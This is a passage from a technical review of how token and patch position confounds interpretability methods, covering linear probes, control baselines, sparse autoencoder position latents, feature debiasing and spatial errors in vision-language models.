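|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always 3.5 m) | 1.25 m | 1.25 m | none |
| Row only | 1.00 m | 2.00 m | none |
| Objects only | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 1 |
| Row and objects | 0 m | 2.00 m | 1 |

The last probe easily beats the position-only baseline, but it fails when the usual layout changes because it still depends on position. A probe that beats this baseline must use some information besides position, but it may use position too.

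Another option is to subtract from each hidden state the average at its position, as *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* does. A linear probe then can't learn position from the hidden states, so a distance probe has to rely on differences between patches at the same position. But the subtraction can remove genuine evidence too. If a model recognises carpet, and carpet is usually at the bottom, the average for the bottom rows includes some of the carpet signal.

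### Position in prompts and reasoning traces

Text probes face the same problem, because many properties are more common in some parts of a text than in others. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to label the steps in a model's written reasoning, such as extracting facts or giving the final answer. A classifier given only a step's position, as which of 50 equal segments of the trace it occupied, did well on some labels, especially those two. The hidden-state probe still beat it on every label in all three models.

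How well position alone predicts a probe's target depends on the task. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of a programming task predicted whether the model's code would work with an AUC of 0.88. Prompt length alone, which is also the position of that token, gave an AUC of 0.66. *ROM* (2026) probed the hidden states of Qwen3 8B for signs of overthinking. Position alone was no better than chance there, and the hidden-state probes remained about 85% accurate under controls for position and wording.

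A stricter approach trains control probes on altered labels, a method Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) applied this method to two language models in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They copied hidden states from a reasoning trace into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded which copies led to the right answer. A probe then predicted this outcome from the hidden state. Copies from early in the trace succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating the state's position in the trace.

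Averaged over 25 tasks, the probe had an AUC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared it with two controls:

- The first control gave all states at the same position one random label, so only a probe that could tell positions apart would succeed. It scored about 0.6 in both models.
- The second control kept the real success rate at each position but shuffled which questions succeeded there. It scored 0.55 in Llama and 0.53 in Qwen.

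The first result confirms that the hidden states reveal position. The second matters more for the confound, because it shows that the real link between position and success explains little of the probe's score. But in one task, Qwen's probe scored only 0.52, slightly worse than the control with random labels.

Researchers can also remove the correlation when they design the data. In a probing test on their boxes task, Enouen and Galhotra varied which object appeared at which place in the list, so knowing the place did not help a probe name the object. In *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each image token's position in two vision-language models. Each probe covers a single position, so position cannot help it, but it gets only one training example per image.

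### Scene depth in an untrained network

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) used linear probes at each layer of a supervised ViT-B/16 to estimate the average distance of each image patch. The images came from NYU Depth V2, a collection of indoor photographs with measured distances. The lowest average error was about 88 centimetres, at layer 8. In the baseline, which was the same network with random weights, the lowest error was still about 107 centimetres.

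Sanghavi thinks this floor probably comes from the positional encodings, because the bottom of an indoor photograph tends to show nearer surfaces. The paper states that training improves on the floor by 23%, but the two errors give 18%, or 22% if both networks are compared at layer 8.

The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it with a position-only baseline, which would have needed only the average distance at each of the 196 positions. An untrained network also passes on some of each patch's content, and probes seem to use it. In Sanghavi's other task, detecting patches that contain an object boundary, probes of the untrained network reached an average precision of about 0.60, compared with 0.34 for guessing, even though boundaries should depend little on position. Image content may therefore also account for part of the 0.107 floor.

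However, position may help the distance probe more after training than it does in the untrained network. Training could make the row easier to read from the network's representations, which would improve the probe's results even if the network had learned nothing about distance.

Position could also affect how the score changes across layers. The error rises to 0.0992 in the last layer, and Sanghavi concludes that the network discards geometric information as it specialises in classification. But exact position becomes much harder to read in the late layers of a similar supervised model, so the error may rise because the distance probe has less information about position. To check this, one could also give the probe the average distance at each patch's position as an input. The probe would then have the same access to position at every layer, and any remaining rise in error would have to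 come from something else.

### What removing one direction adds

Sanghavi also tested whether distance lies along a single direction by removing the direction of the probe's weight vector w from every hidden state and applying the same probe again. The error rose by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. Removing a random direction usually changed the error by less than 1%, though by 9% at the input.

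The large rise is less informative than it seems. The probe predicts w·h + b, where b is a constant. If ŵ is the unit vector along w, the altered hidden state is h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, and the prediction becomes

w·h′ + b = w·h − (h·ŵ)(w·ŵ) + b = b.

The probe now gives the same output for every patch, regardless of what the network represents. A probe that read only the row would fail in the same way. Random directions do little harm because, in 768 dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to w.

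Removing the probe's direction leaves it predicting b, so the size of the rise in error depends only on how good a guess b is. The smaller rise at layer 6 therefore cannot show that distance is spread over several directions there, which Sanghavi suggests as a possible explanation. When the study removed the direction gradually, the error rose smoothly because the prediction moves in a straight line from w·h + b to b. Sanghavi takes the smooth rise as evidence against circularity, but it follows from the formula. Sanghavi acknowledges that the test shows only what the probe needs, not what the model uses to classify images.

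The ablation gives a baseline for judging the untrained network's score. At layer 6, the constant prediction b had an error of 0.1305, so the best constant guess has an error of at most 0.1305. The trained network's probe improves on 0.1305 by 0.043, and the untrained network's probe by 0.0235. Whatever the untrained network passes on, including position, therefore accounts for at most 55% of the trained network's improvement over the best constant guess.

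Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on three models trained without labels. They removed the main directions of a distance probe, and the same probe then failed on what was left. A new probe trained on the remainder would be more informative, because it could detect distance information in directions the first probe did not use.

### When the code changes between layers

A probe trained at one layer can fail at the next even if all the information is still there. Suppose one layer stores the row, measured from the middle of the image, along one direction, and the next layer stores it at the same scale along a direction at an angle θ to the first. The old probe then reads only cos θ times the true value, so

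R² = 1 − (1 − cos θ)².

This gives 0.75 at 60 degrees, 0 at 90 degrees and −3 if the direction reverses. A new probe would score 1 in every case.

Directions change between layers often enough that the tuned lens, a tool for reading a language model's developing prediction at each layer, fits a separate linear map and offset for every layer, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes. A probe's failure to transfer between layers is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), probes for the state of a number puzzle transferred almost perfectly among layers 4 to 7, but probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer. The paper concludes that the representation is absent in the early layers, but this follows only if the early probes also fail at their own layers, because a change of direction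 would also prevent transfer.

The same problem affects another of Sanghavi's experiments. For 20 pairs of images, Sanghavi swapped only the component along the distance direction at one layer, then measured how far the predictions at later layers moved towards the other image's distances. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained at layer 9, but after a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained at layer 2. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer.

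However, each layer has its own probe with its own weight vector. If layer 9 passed the change on unaltered, and its probe had a weight vector of the same length as layer 8's but 40 degrees away, 77% of the effect would remain (cos 40°). The weight vectors could differ this much even if the network's code changed little. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each of their probes five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar weight vectors. The median cosine similarity was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen. The difference between the average hidden states of the two classes was far more stable, with a similarity of 0.99. Comparing positional averages is therefore safer than comparing probe weights when checking whether a positional code has moved between layers.

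Even with a new probe at every layer, the ranking of layers depends on what the probe measures. In DINOv2, exact-position accuracy and coordinate R² ranked the layers differently. Pawlowsky and colleagues also fitted a probe to each channel separately. Those scores fell with depth in DINOv2 but rose in DINOv3, which applies RoPE at every layer. If single-channel scores fall while overall R² stays steady, position may have spread over combinations of channels, which a researcher probing one channel at a time would mistake for a loss of position information.

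### Comparing different types of layer

Averaging probe accuracy by layer type can also mislead, because position is easier to read at some depths than at others. The decoder of *VectraYX-Vision-1B* has 22 layers, numbered from 0. Every fourth layer is NoPE and the rest use RoPE. A probe predicted which quarter of the image each token came from. Its accuracy was 55% at the input, 94% at layer 12 and 88% at the last layer, compared with 25% by chance.

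The RoPE layers averaged 0.886 and the NoPE layers 0.905, largely because the first three layers all use RoPE and score low, as position is still hard to read there. Without them, the RoPE average is 0.917, which is above the NoPE average, so the original gap doesn't show that NoPE preserves position better. The paper attributes the gap to the decline in the last layers, but the RoPE layers from 16 onwards average 0.910, so they raise the RoPE average.

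To remove the overall trend, the paper compares each layer's accuracy a(ℓ) with the average of its two neighbours:

r(ℓ) = a(ℓ) − [a(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ + 1)] / 2.

For layer 19, this is 0.899 − (0.919 + 0.891)/2 = −0.006. All five NoPE layers have negative values, averaging −0.0055, compared with +0.0029 for RoPE layers after the first three. The RoPE average is positive partly because a dip at one layer raises r at both of its neighbours.

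The pattern is consistent, but the evidence for it is weak. With NoPE at every fourth layer, the sequence can start in only four places. Any given one would have the lowest average by chance a quarter of the time, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.25. The results also come from a single checkpoint, with 30 images for training the probe and 10 for testing it.

The paper argues that some deficit is expected because a NoPE layer can pass on position but not add it. This may be too strong, because if the decoder applies its causal mask to image tokens, a NoPE layer can compute position from the mask, as Kazemnejad and colleagues proved. It would be better to train models that differ only in how their layers are arranged, then compare them at the same depth.

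### What each control rules out

No single control covers every way in which position can mislead a probe.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe is only fitting noise | Whether it reads position or the property |
| Untrained network | The architecture and raw input explain the whole score | Whether the baseline score comes from position or content |
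| Position-only baseline | Position explains the whole score | How much the probe still relies on position |
| Held-out positions | The probe has memorised a value for each place | Whether it follows a smooth trend across places |
| Shuffled patch contents | Image content reveals position | Whether the model works the same way on intact images |
| Images with no preferred direction | The usual layout of a scene reveals position | Whether the result holds for ordinary photographs |
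| Changing the position signal | The model's output does not depend on position | Whether unfamiliar inputs caused the change |

Even random weights can carry information to a later token about where something happened earlier in the text, so a probe can score above chance on an untrained network. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the hidden states of one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, and used a probe on the last token to identify the sentence. The probe was right 37% of the time before the model had any training, compared with 11% with shuffled labels, and 98% of the time early in the model's training.

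Testing a probe on held-out positions is a weak control for distance, because a probe that has learned a smooth trend can extend it to positions outside its training data. When Pawlowsky and colleagues left whole bands of the image out of the training data for their coordinate probes, the results hardly changed. In the invented dataset, a probe trained on rows 1, 2 and 4 could predict the average for row 3 perfectly without any information about the objects there.

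Images with no preferred direction, such as white noise or a uniform microscope image, can test trained distance probes in addition to position probes. If a distance probe's predictions change steadily from the top to the bottom of such an image, the trend must come from position. The trend may be larger or smaller in photographs, where content varies more.

Interventions are still needed because a probe can sometimes read position information that the model cannot use, as happened in the hybrid vision transformer with its rotations off.

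Some researchers prefer linear probes, but *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that others argue for the most powerful probe available, because a weak one can miss information. Position can confound both kinds of probe, since even a linear probe can often read it.

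## How does position appear among the features that interpretability tools extract?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct the whole hidden state, including any position information in it. Unlike a probe, it isn't trained to predict a particular property, so there is no target for which position could serve as a proxy.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are poorly suited to representing position. Training pushes each latent to be off for most tokens, which suits rare features such as mentions of a particular bridge, but every token has a position, so the position signal is always on. An SAE also reconstructs hidden states from separate directions, whereas positions often lie along a smooth curve or sheet that doesn't divide naturally into parts.

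### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose the positions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Four latents that point right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point exactly. The point at 30 degrees, for example, is 0.87 times "right" plus 0.5 times "up". Each latent is active for half of the positions. The circle has two dimensions but needs four latents here, because activations cannot be negative, so each axis takes two latents pointing in opposite directions.

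More latents would lower the training penalty. In many SAEs, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations, which is 1.37 at 30 degrees. A latent that pointed exactly at 30 degrees would need an activation of only 1. If neighbouring latents are an angle φ apart and the two nearest ones reconstruct each point, the average sum is

2 tan(φ/2) / φ, with φ in radians.

Other SAEs limit the number of active latents instead. If only the nearest latent may be active, extra latents reduce the reconstruction error.

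| Latents | Positions where each is active | Average sum of activations | Squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 25% | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 8% | 1.01 | 0.6% |

A real encoder can only approximate these ideal activations, but Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found a similar division when they trained SAEs on a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Each latent covered its own arc.

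They worry that such latents could take the place of rarer features. If the sum of activations has a weight of 0.1 in the training loss, going from 8 latents to 24 lowers the loss by 0.005 per token, or 0.0003 per added latent. A latent for some other feature of length 1 lowers it by 0.9 each time that feature occurs. Each added position latent therefore lowers the average loss more than a latent for any such feature that occurs less than about once in 3,000 tokens. The gain shrinks quickly on a circle, and the next 24 latents would lower the loss more only than latents for features rarer than one token in 50,000. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a curve on which the gain shrinks more slowly, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

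They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points in their experiments also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not divide the shape into many small pieces.

### Local latents at GPT-2's input

At GPT-2's input, each position has one fixed vector, so that vector's distance from the centre does not vary. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, examined an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on the sum of GPT-2 small's word and position vectors in texts of up to 128 tokens. They averaged each latent's activation at each position over all possible words and found about 50 latents that respond to position, almost none of which also respond to particular words.

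Most of the 50 latents cover a range of neighbouring positions, while the first few positions have latents of their own. Before the SAE sets negative values to zero, a latent's response along the text is close to a sine wave, with only one crest above zero. The SAE therefore represents the smooth helix of GPT-2's position vectors as a series of separate bumps in activation. Chughtai and Lau point out that one can describe each latent accurately and still miss the curve, because a description of a single latent doesn't include how its direction relates to the others.

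The SAE also fails beyond position 128. Latents for earlier positions activate there, as do latents for words that aren't in the text. One latent that normally detects arrows such as "->" responded to the word piece "leep". Someone reading the latents could mistake an unfamiliar position for a change in content. According to the two researchers, SAEs for Pythia, which uses RoPE, don't seem to have this problem.

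### Curves that SAEs break into fragments

Large SAEs on newer models usually fall between the two solutions for the circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts that vary continuously, such as years, temperatures and colours. Reconstructing the curve for one of these concepts took many more latents than the curve has dimensions, and the latents overlapped. Some of the latents for years responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

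Bhalla and colleagues built artificial hidden states from known shapes, including circles and helices, and found that the sparsity setting determined how an SAE represented them. A small group of latents covered each shape best when the SAE could use about four latents at a time. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with more, many redundant latents were active at each point.

To study such a curve, a researcher first has to find all its latents. Comparing their directions does not work well, because latents that belong together can point in very different directions. In the four-latent circle, "right" is perpendicular to "up" and opposite to "left". In a small test on three concepts, Bhalla and colleagues got clearer groups by looking at which latents tend to be active together and which never are, after adjusting for how often each is active.

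They did not test token position, and their grouping method may be less suited to it because it deliberately discounts latents that are active for nearly every token. Such a latent is active alongside almost any other, so being active together is weak evidence that the two are related.

### Latents that are active for many tokens

Position also appears as a few latents that are active on many tokens. In several SAEs trained in 2024 on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the most frequently active latent was active on about 40% of tokens and responded more strongly later in the text. The second was active on about 35% and responded more strongly earlier in the text, except at the first token. The third was active on about 30% and responded most strongly at the first token. The SAEs thus captured position differently at layer 8 than at the model's input, although they also differed in design.

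*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examines latents that are active for more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Researchers had disagreed about whether these dense latents reflect something in the model or are a side effect of SAE training, and some had tried to suppress them. The paper identifies six types of dense latent.

| Type | What the latents represent |
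|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence |
| Context-binding | The current topic of a passage, with a different meaning in each text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next word, some of which control how confident the prediction is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" |
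| Principal component | The direction in which hidden states vary most |

The position latents were identified by measuring how far each hidden state extends along a latent's direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. A latent counted as positional if this value had a rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text.

Latents for sentences and paragraphs occur mainly before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole text occur throughout the model. Gemma 2 uses RoPE, so its layers must compute this position themselves. The text-position latents in late layers are evidence that the model still represents rough position there, but a correlation of 0.4 gives little information about precision. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers added only for formatting, so they seem to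 track real paragraphs.

The search can find only latents whose direction rises or falls steadily with position. A latent active only from tokens 400 to 625 would be on for 22% of tokens, enough to count as dense. But its correlation with position would be about zero, because the range lies in the middle of the text. Some dense latents that cover part of a curve may therefore be among the unexplained ones, which make up more than half of the total.

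Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from SAE training. They trained an SAE on the last layer, then removed the directions spanned by its dense latents from every hidden state. A second SAE, trained on what remained, had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The results were similar for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

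This is good evidence that the hidden states contain dense signals, but weaker evidence about position, because other types of dense latent dominate in the last layer. In a public SAE for that layer, 40% of the dense latents were nullspace latents and 20% were alphabet latents. Repeating the test before layer 10 and removing only the position latents would show whether an SAE replaces them with others. The test also cannot show that each latent matches one variable in the model. Dense latents are so often active together that an SAE could reconstruct the hidden states equally well if a latent mixed two signals.

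Most latents that are active for over 30% of tokens come in opposite pairs, as on the four-latent circle. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports similar latents in DINOv2, where three of the SAE's 32,000 latents are active throughout the dataset and mark patches on the left, right and bottom. None marks the top, perhaps because one latent can cover a whole axis if the SAE's constant vector represents one end. This SAE uses only about eight latents per token, so even one or two for position are a large share.

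Position latents are easy to overlook because the tokens that activate one most strongly have only their position in common. Plotting a latent's average activation at each position would make the pattern obvious.

### Output channels that are nearly pure position

Position can be visible even without an SAE. Pawlowsky and colleagues fitted a probe to each channel, or entry, of DINOv2's final hidden states. A few channels were almost pure ramps, with values that rise steadily across the image or outwards from its centre. These channels showed the same gradients in satellite images, microscope images and ordinary photographs.

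A probe using all channels together could predict left-right, up-down, diagonal and radial ramps with an R² of 0.8 or more. Single channels become more positional with depth in DINOv3. They become less positional in DINOv2, although the probe's R² stays fairly level there. The table gives R² for the row and column together at the output of several models.

| Model | Position scheme | Trained with labels or captions | Microscope images | White noise |
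|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | RoPE | No | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2, small | Learned APE | No | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Masked autoencoder, base | Learned APE | No | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeiT, base | Learned APE | Yes | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, base | Learned APE | Yes | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| EVA02, base | RoPE | Yes | 0.09 | −0.10 |

RoPE models have both the highest and the lowest scores on microscope images, so the position scheme alone does not determine how strongly the output encodes position. *INSID3* suggests that DINOv3's strong position signal is a by-product of a training term that keeps the similarities between patches stable, but does not test this.

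A small experiment shows which positional encoding schemes allow such ramps. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to turn a fixed grid of random vectors into row and column coordinates. The layer succeeded with sinusoidal, learned and rotary encodings, but failed with ALiBi and with no positional encoding.

Setting DINOv2's four most positional ramp channels to zero hardly lowered R², so the model also stores position outside the ramp channels. Deleting a channel or latent that clearly tracks position therefore may not remove position.

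### Repairing the features with ALiBi

Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced DINOv2's position vectors with a two-dimensional form of ALiBi to stop these ramps from spoiling the segmentation of microscope images. Distances in this version wrap around, so the leftmost column counts as next to the rightmost. This leaves the position signal with no border to serve as a reference point.

They fine-tuned this model on ordinary photographs to reproduce the original DINOv2's features, with the four most positional channels set to zero. The targets still contained plenty of position information, but the new model had little means of reproducing it. A control version with sinusoidal encoding, trained the same way, learned the position ramps again, which shows that the choice of encoding matters, not just the retraining.

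The repair did not noticeably harm the features on ordinary photographs. On VOC12, a standard segmentation benchmark, the ALiBi version scored 0.769 and the original 0.762. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

The gain was much larger on microscope images of a nickel alloy. The researchers drew a few strokes on five images to label the materials, trained a classifier on the marked pixels and tested it on 17 other images. With the fewest labels, the ALiBi features scored 0.57 and the original features 0.29. With more labels, their best scores were 0.75 and 0.69. Pawlowsky and colleagues attribute the gain to the weaker position signal. That explanation is likely, since a classifier with few examples can easily pick up an accidental link with position, but the fine-tuning may also have improved the features in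 other ways.

Position matters less when the classifier is trained with many labels. When the researchers shifted the VOC12 images sideways, wrapping whatever went past one edge around to the other, the original DINOv2's score fell only from 0.762 to 0.760. The classifier had therefore learned to rely mostly on content.

The ALiBi model also has drawbacks. On images much larger than those it was trained on, its features describe local colour and texture more than whole objects. It needs about three times as much memory for an image of 1,500 × 1,500 pixels. Position can also be useful in itself, for example in images of layered materials.

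### When to remove position, and what goes with it

Retraining is expensive, so several methods remove position from finished features. *INSID3* feeds DINOv3 an image of random noise and collects the main directions of the resulting features as the columns of a matrix B. It then replaces each feature vector x with

x − BBᵀx,

which deletes everything along those directions. *DINO-KNN* (2026) uses the same procedure, with one B for all images. *Franca* instead learns directions that predict the row and column, removes them and repeats the process.

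The noise method may remove more than position. Neither paper's formula subtracts the average feature before finding the main directions, so one of those directions may represent what all patches of a noise image share.

*INSID3* removes position from the features only in some steps. It compares features without the positional directions when finding an object in a second image, so that patches do not match just because they are in the same place. Removing these directions raised the share of correctly matched points by up to 6.6 percentage points in a related task. It uses the original features when grouping the patches of one image into regions, since neighbouring patches often belong together.

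Deleting a direction also deletes any content that lies along it. If the features of floor and ceiling patches differ by a vector at 30 degrees to the only positional direction, deleting that direction halves the distance between them, because sin 30° is 0.5. Subtracting the average feature at each position preserves the difference between two patches at the same position, because both lose the same vector. However, it leaves behind any position information that varies with content.

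Removing the position signal from inside the model can do more damage. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) switched off the position embeddings of vision transformers and tested whether a linear map could predict a patch's features from those of a patch elsewhere in the image. In most models, the map's predictions were then almost equally good at every distance, so features at different places had become nearly interchangeable. Pawlowsky and colleagues fine-tuned a version of DINOv2 without positional encoding, and it could not distinguish a white patch on a cat's shoulder from the white background, because the two differ only in their surroundings.

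A researcher who wants to know which objects a model recognises, or who has few labelled examples, has good reason to remove position from the features and compare the results with those from the original features. Position should stay in when the goal is to explain how the model computes its output, because attention heads may use it, and an explanation without it would describe a different network. In an SAE, researchers can keep the position latents in the reconstruction, label them as a group, and study the other latents separately.

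Designers can also separate position from content from the start. Lequeu and colleagues improved probing results on 42 of 65 linguistic phenomena by giving position its own stream, so this separation can make content easier to probe without discarding either.

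## Does the fading of position explain spatial errors in vision-language models?

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and most have three parts. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into patch vectors. A connector converts these into vectors that fit the language model, which then processes them as image tokens alongside the question. Earlier models often confused left and right when relating two objects, even when they recognised both.

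One possible explanation for spatial errors is that the encoder blurs patch position in its last layers, the connector passes on only what remains, and the language model makes little use of it. Position does fade in some encoders, but that alone doesn't show that the fading causes wrong answers.

### How well current models do

Vision-language models make fewer spatial errors than they used to. Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Semantics* that it correctly answered 57% of the two-dimensional questions in the benchmark CV-Bench. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* The table below gives these models' scores on left-right questions from CV-Bench and What'sUp. The CV-Bench questions show ordinary photographs and offer two answers, while the What'sUp questions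 show two objects in controlled arrangements and offer four.

| Model | CV-Bench, left-right | What'sUp, left-right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| InternVL3-2B | 72% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90% | 85% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 99% |

These are open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the strongest closed models may do better.

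A model can also score well by guessing what is usual. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, checked for this by pairing each caption with an unrelated image. On a test of who does what to whom, LLaVA-1.5 chose the right caption 93% of the time with the correct image and 89% with the wrong one. On a set with equal numbers of left and right answers, the newer Qwen3.6 scored 75% with the correct image and 49% with the wrong one, so it used the image but still made many errors. Those scores come from the probabilities the model gave to each answer, not from its written replies.

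Questions that combine two views of a scene are harder. *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which the model must give the direction of an object in the second view as if standing in the first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27%, about the same as guessing, while people scored 51%.

### Is the encoder's position code too blurred?

Telling which of two objects is further left takes much less precision than identifying the exact patch each one is in. In the worked grid, an exact-position accuracy of 20%, which DINOv2 reaches in its last layer, corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.93 patches. If a model subtracts one noisy column number from another, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.93 × √2, or about 1.3 patches. The model would then get the order wrong 22% of the time for objects in neighbouring columns,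 6% for objects two columns apart and less than 0.01% for objects five columns apart. Noise of this size would therefore cause errors mainly when one object is almost directly above the other.

Some encoders may preserve position less precisely than this. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, and when Pawlowsky and colleagues trained probes to predict coordinates from CLIP's final features, they got an R² of only 0.12, although the probes had few training examples.

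The encoder's position code matters for spatial answers. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the position numbers in the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its What'sUp score fell from 87% to 9%. On questions about object attributes, the same change lowered the score only from 91% to 86%. Random guessing would score well above 9% on What'sUp, so the shuffle must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers as well as removing information.

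Cui, Yang and colleagues ran a more specific test. They left every pixel in place but gave each patch the column number it would have in a mirror image. With W columns numbered from 0, column w becomes

w′ = W − 1 − w.

They then compared the model's answer with its answer when the image itself was flipped. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B, the two answers matched on 84–93% of the CV-Bench left-right questions. The models' original answers matched their answers for the flipped image on only 6–20%. Among up-down questions that the models answered correctly for both the original and a flipped image, mirroring the columns changed just 3–8% of the answers.

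Because there are only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes an answer produces the mirrored one. The researchers therefore also rearranged the columns at random. Rearrangements that reversed the order of the two objects changed the answer more often than those that preserved it, by 19–31 percentage points. So the answers tend to follow the order of the objects in the position code, but disruption accounts for part of the effect.

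The location of the effect is also evidence against a simple account of fading. Qwen2.5-VL encoders use RoPE in all 32 blocks. In the 3B model, mirroring the columns in the last block alone had the full effect. In the 7B model, it changed 73% of the answers that were correct for both the original and the flipped image, while mirroring them in all blocks changed 95%. Later blocks can restore position information that earlier ones lost, as Mannes and colleagues found in other RoPE encoders.

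### Changing the encoding has mixed results

If weak position information in the encoder causes the errors, strengthening it should reduce them. In *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with four encoders, each with and without a two-dimensional form of RoPE. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with RoPE.

| Encoder | VSR | GQA | CV-Bench 2D | TopViewRS |
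|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.8 → 57.2 | 33.2 → 34.4 | 49.0 → 44.3 | 38.4 → 28.3 |
| SigLIP | 54.9 → 57.7 | 25.6 → 38.4 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 34.9 → 29.5 |
| SigLIP2 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 24.0 → 34.6 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 37.1 → 33.0 |
| AIMv2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 32.5 → 32.3 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 33.9 → 33.8 |

Scores on VSR, which tests whether a model can tell if statements about spatial relations are true, improved with every encoder. Scores on TopViewRS, which uses maps seen from above, fell with every encoder, and scores on CV-Bench fell with three of the four. Scores for counting objects also fell.

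These results neither confirm nor refute the first link. Adding rotations to a pretrained encoder changes its attention as well as its position information, so a drop in score could come from disrupted attention. Mannes and colleagues point out that researchers have judged such fixes only by benchmark scores. Measuring position in the encoder's output before and after the change would show whether the fix worked as intended. Position encoding is unlikely to explain most of the gap between models, since Qwen2.5-VL scored 89% on VSR in the same comparison.

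### Position survives the connector

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) looked for position information just after the connector. Their images showed three objects in a row or a column, and they used a linear probe to predict which of the three places a token's object occupied. The probe was almost always right, which shows that coarse position passes through the connector, but not whether exact position does.

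The probe also classified background tokens above and below the left-hand object as "left", so the position information formed strips across the image. To test whether the model uses these strips, the researchers copied in tokens from another image, chosen so that the colours matched and only the positions changed. Exchanging the whole strips reliably changed the answer, but exchanging just the tokens of the left and right objects did not.

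The same study seems to offer direct evidence that weak position information causes errors. The researchers added the probes' directions to the image tokens of two models, then asked the models about natural photographs. This corrected 40% of the errors in Gemma 3 4B and 54% in Qwen2-VL-2B, while adding random directions corrected 10% and 13%.

As described, however, the change to a token x is

x′ = x + α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + …,

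where the p's are the probe directions and the α's set their strength. Every image token gets the same addition, so the difference between a token on the left and one on the right stays exactly as it was. The intervention cannot have made the positions easier to tell apart at the language model's input. It may instead have changed how the language model processes them. Directions from a horizontal probe also corrected vertical errors nearly as often as those from a vertical probe (33% against 35%), which fits a general effect better than a repair of the coordinate in question. The main results also used a strength chosen separately for each question, although the gains persisted when the researchers chose it on other data.

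### Shuffling the image tokens

The third link, that the language model makes little use of position, rests largely on a shuffling test. Qi and colleagues shuffled LLaVA-1.5's image tokens after the connector. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points on CV-Bench, 0.9 on VQAv2 and 2.7 on GQA. They conclude that the language model treats an image as a "bag of tokens".

But this shuffle doesn't change the contents of each token. If the encoder has encoded "left side" in a token, that information stays there wherever the token is moved. The result therefore shows that the language model hardly needs the order of the tokens, but doesn't show that it ignores position. A model that gets 57% also has few correct spatial answers to lose. Cui, Yang and colleagues point out that shuffling sharply lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a synthetic benchmark where it can't guess the answer from the objects alone.

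Their own tests vary token order and position numbers separately in the language model. With the encoder intact, mirroring either one changed less than 3% of left-right answers. The test of position numbers is weak in Qwen2.5-VL, because its language model uses such slow rotations for the width numbers that mirroring them changes no angle by more than 0.006 radians. In InternVL3-2B, the average change in angle was 0.32 radians, and the answers still hardly changed.

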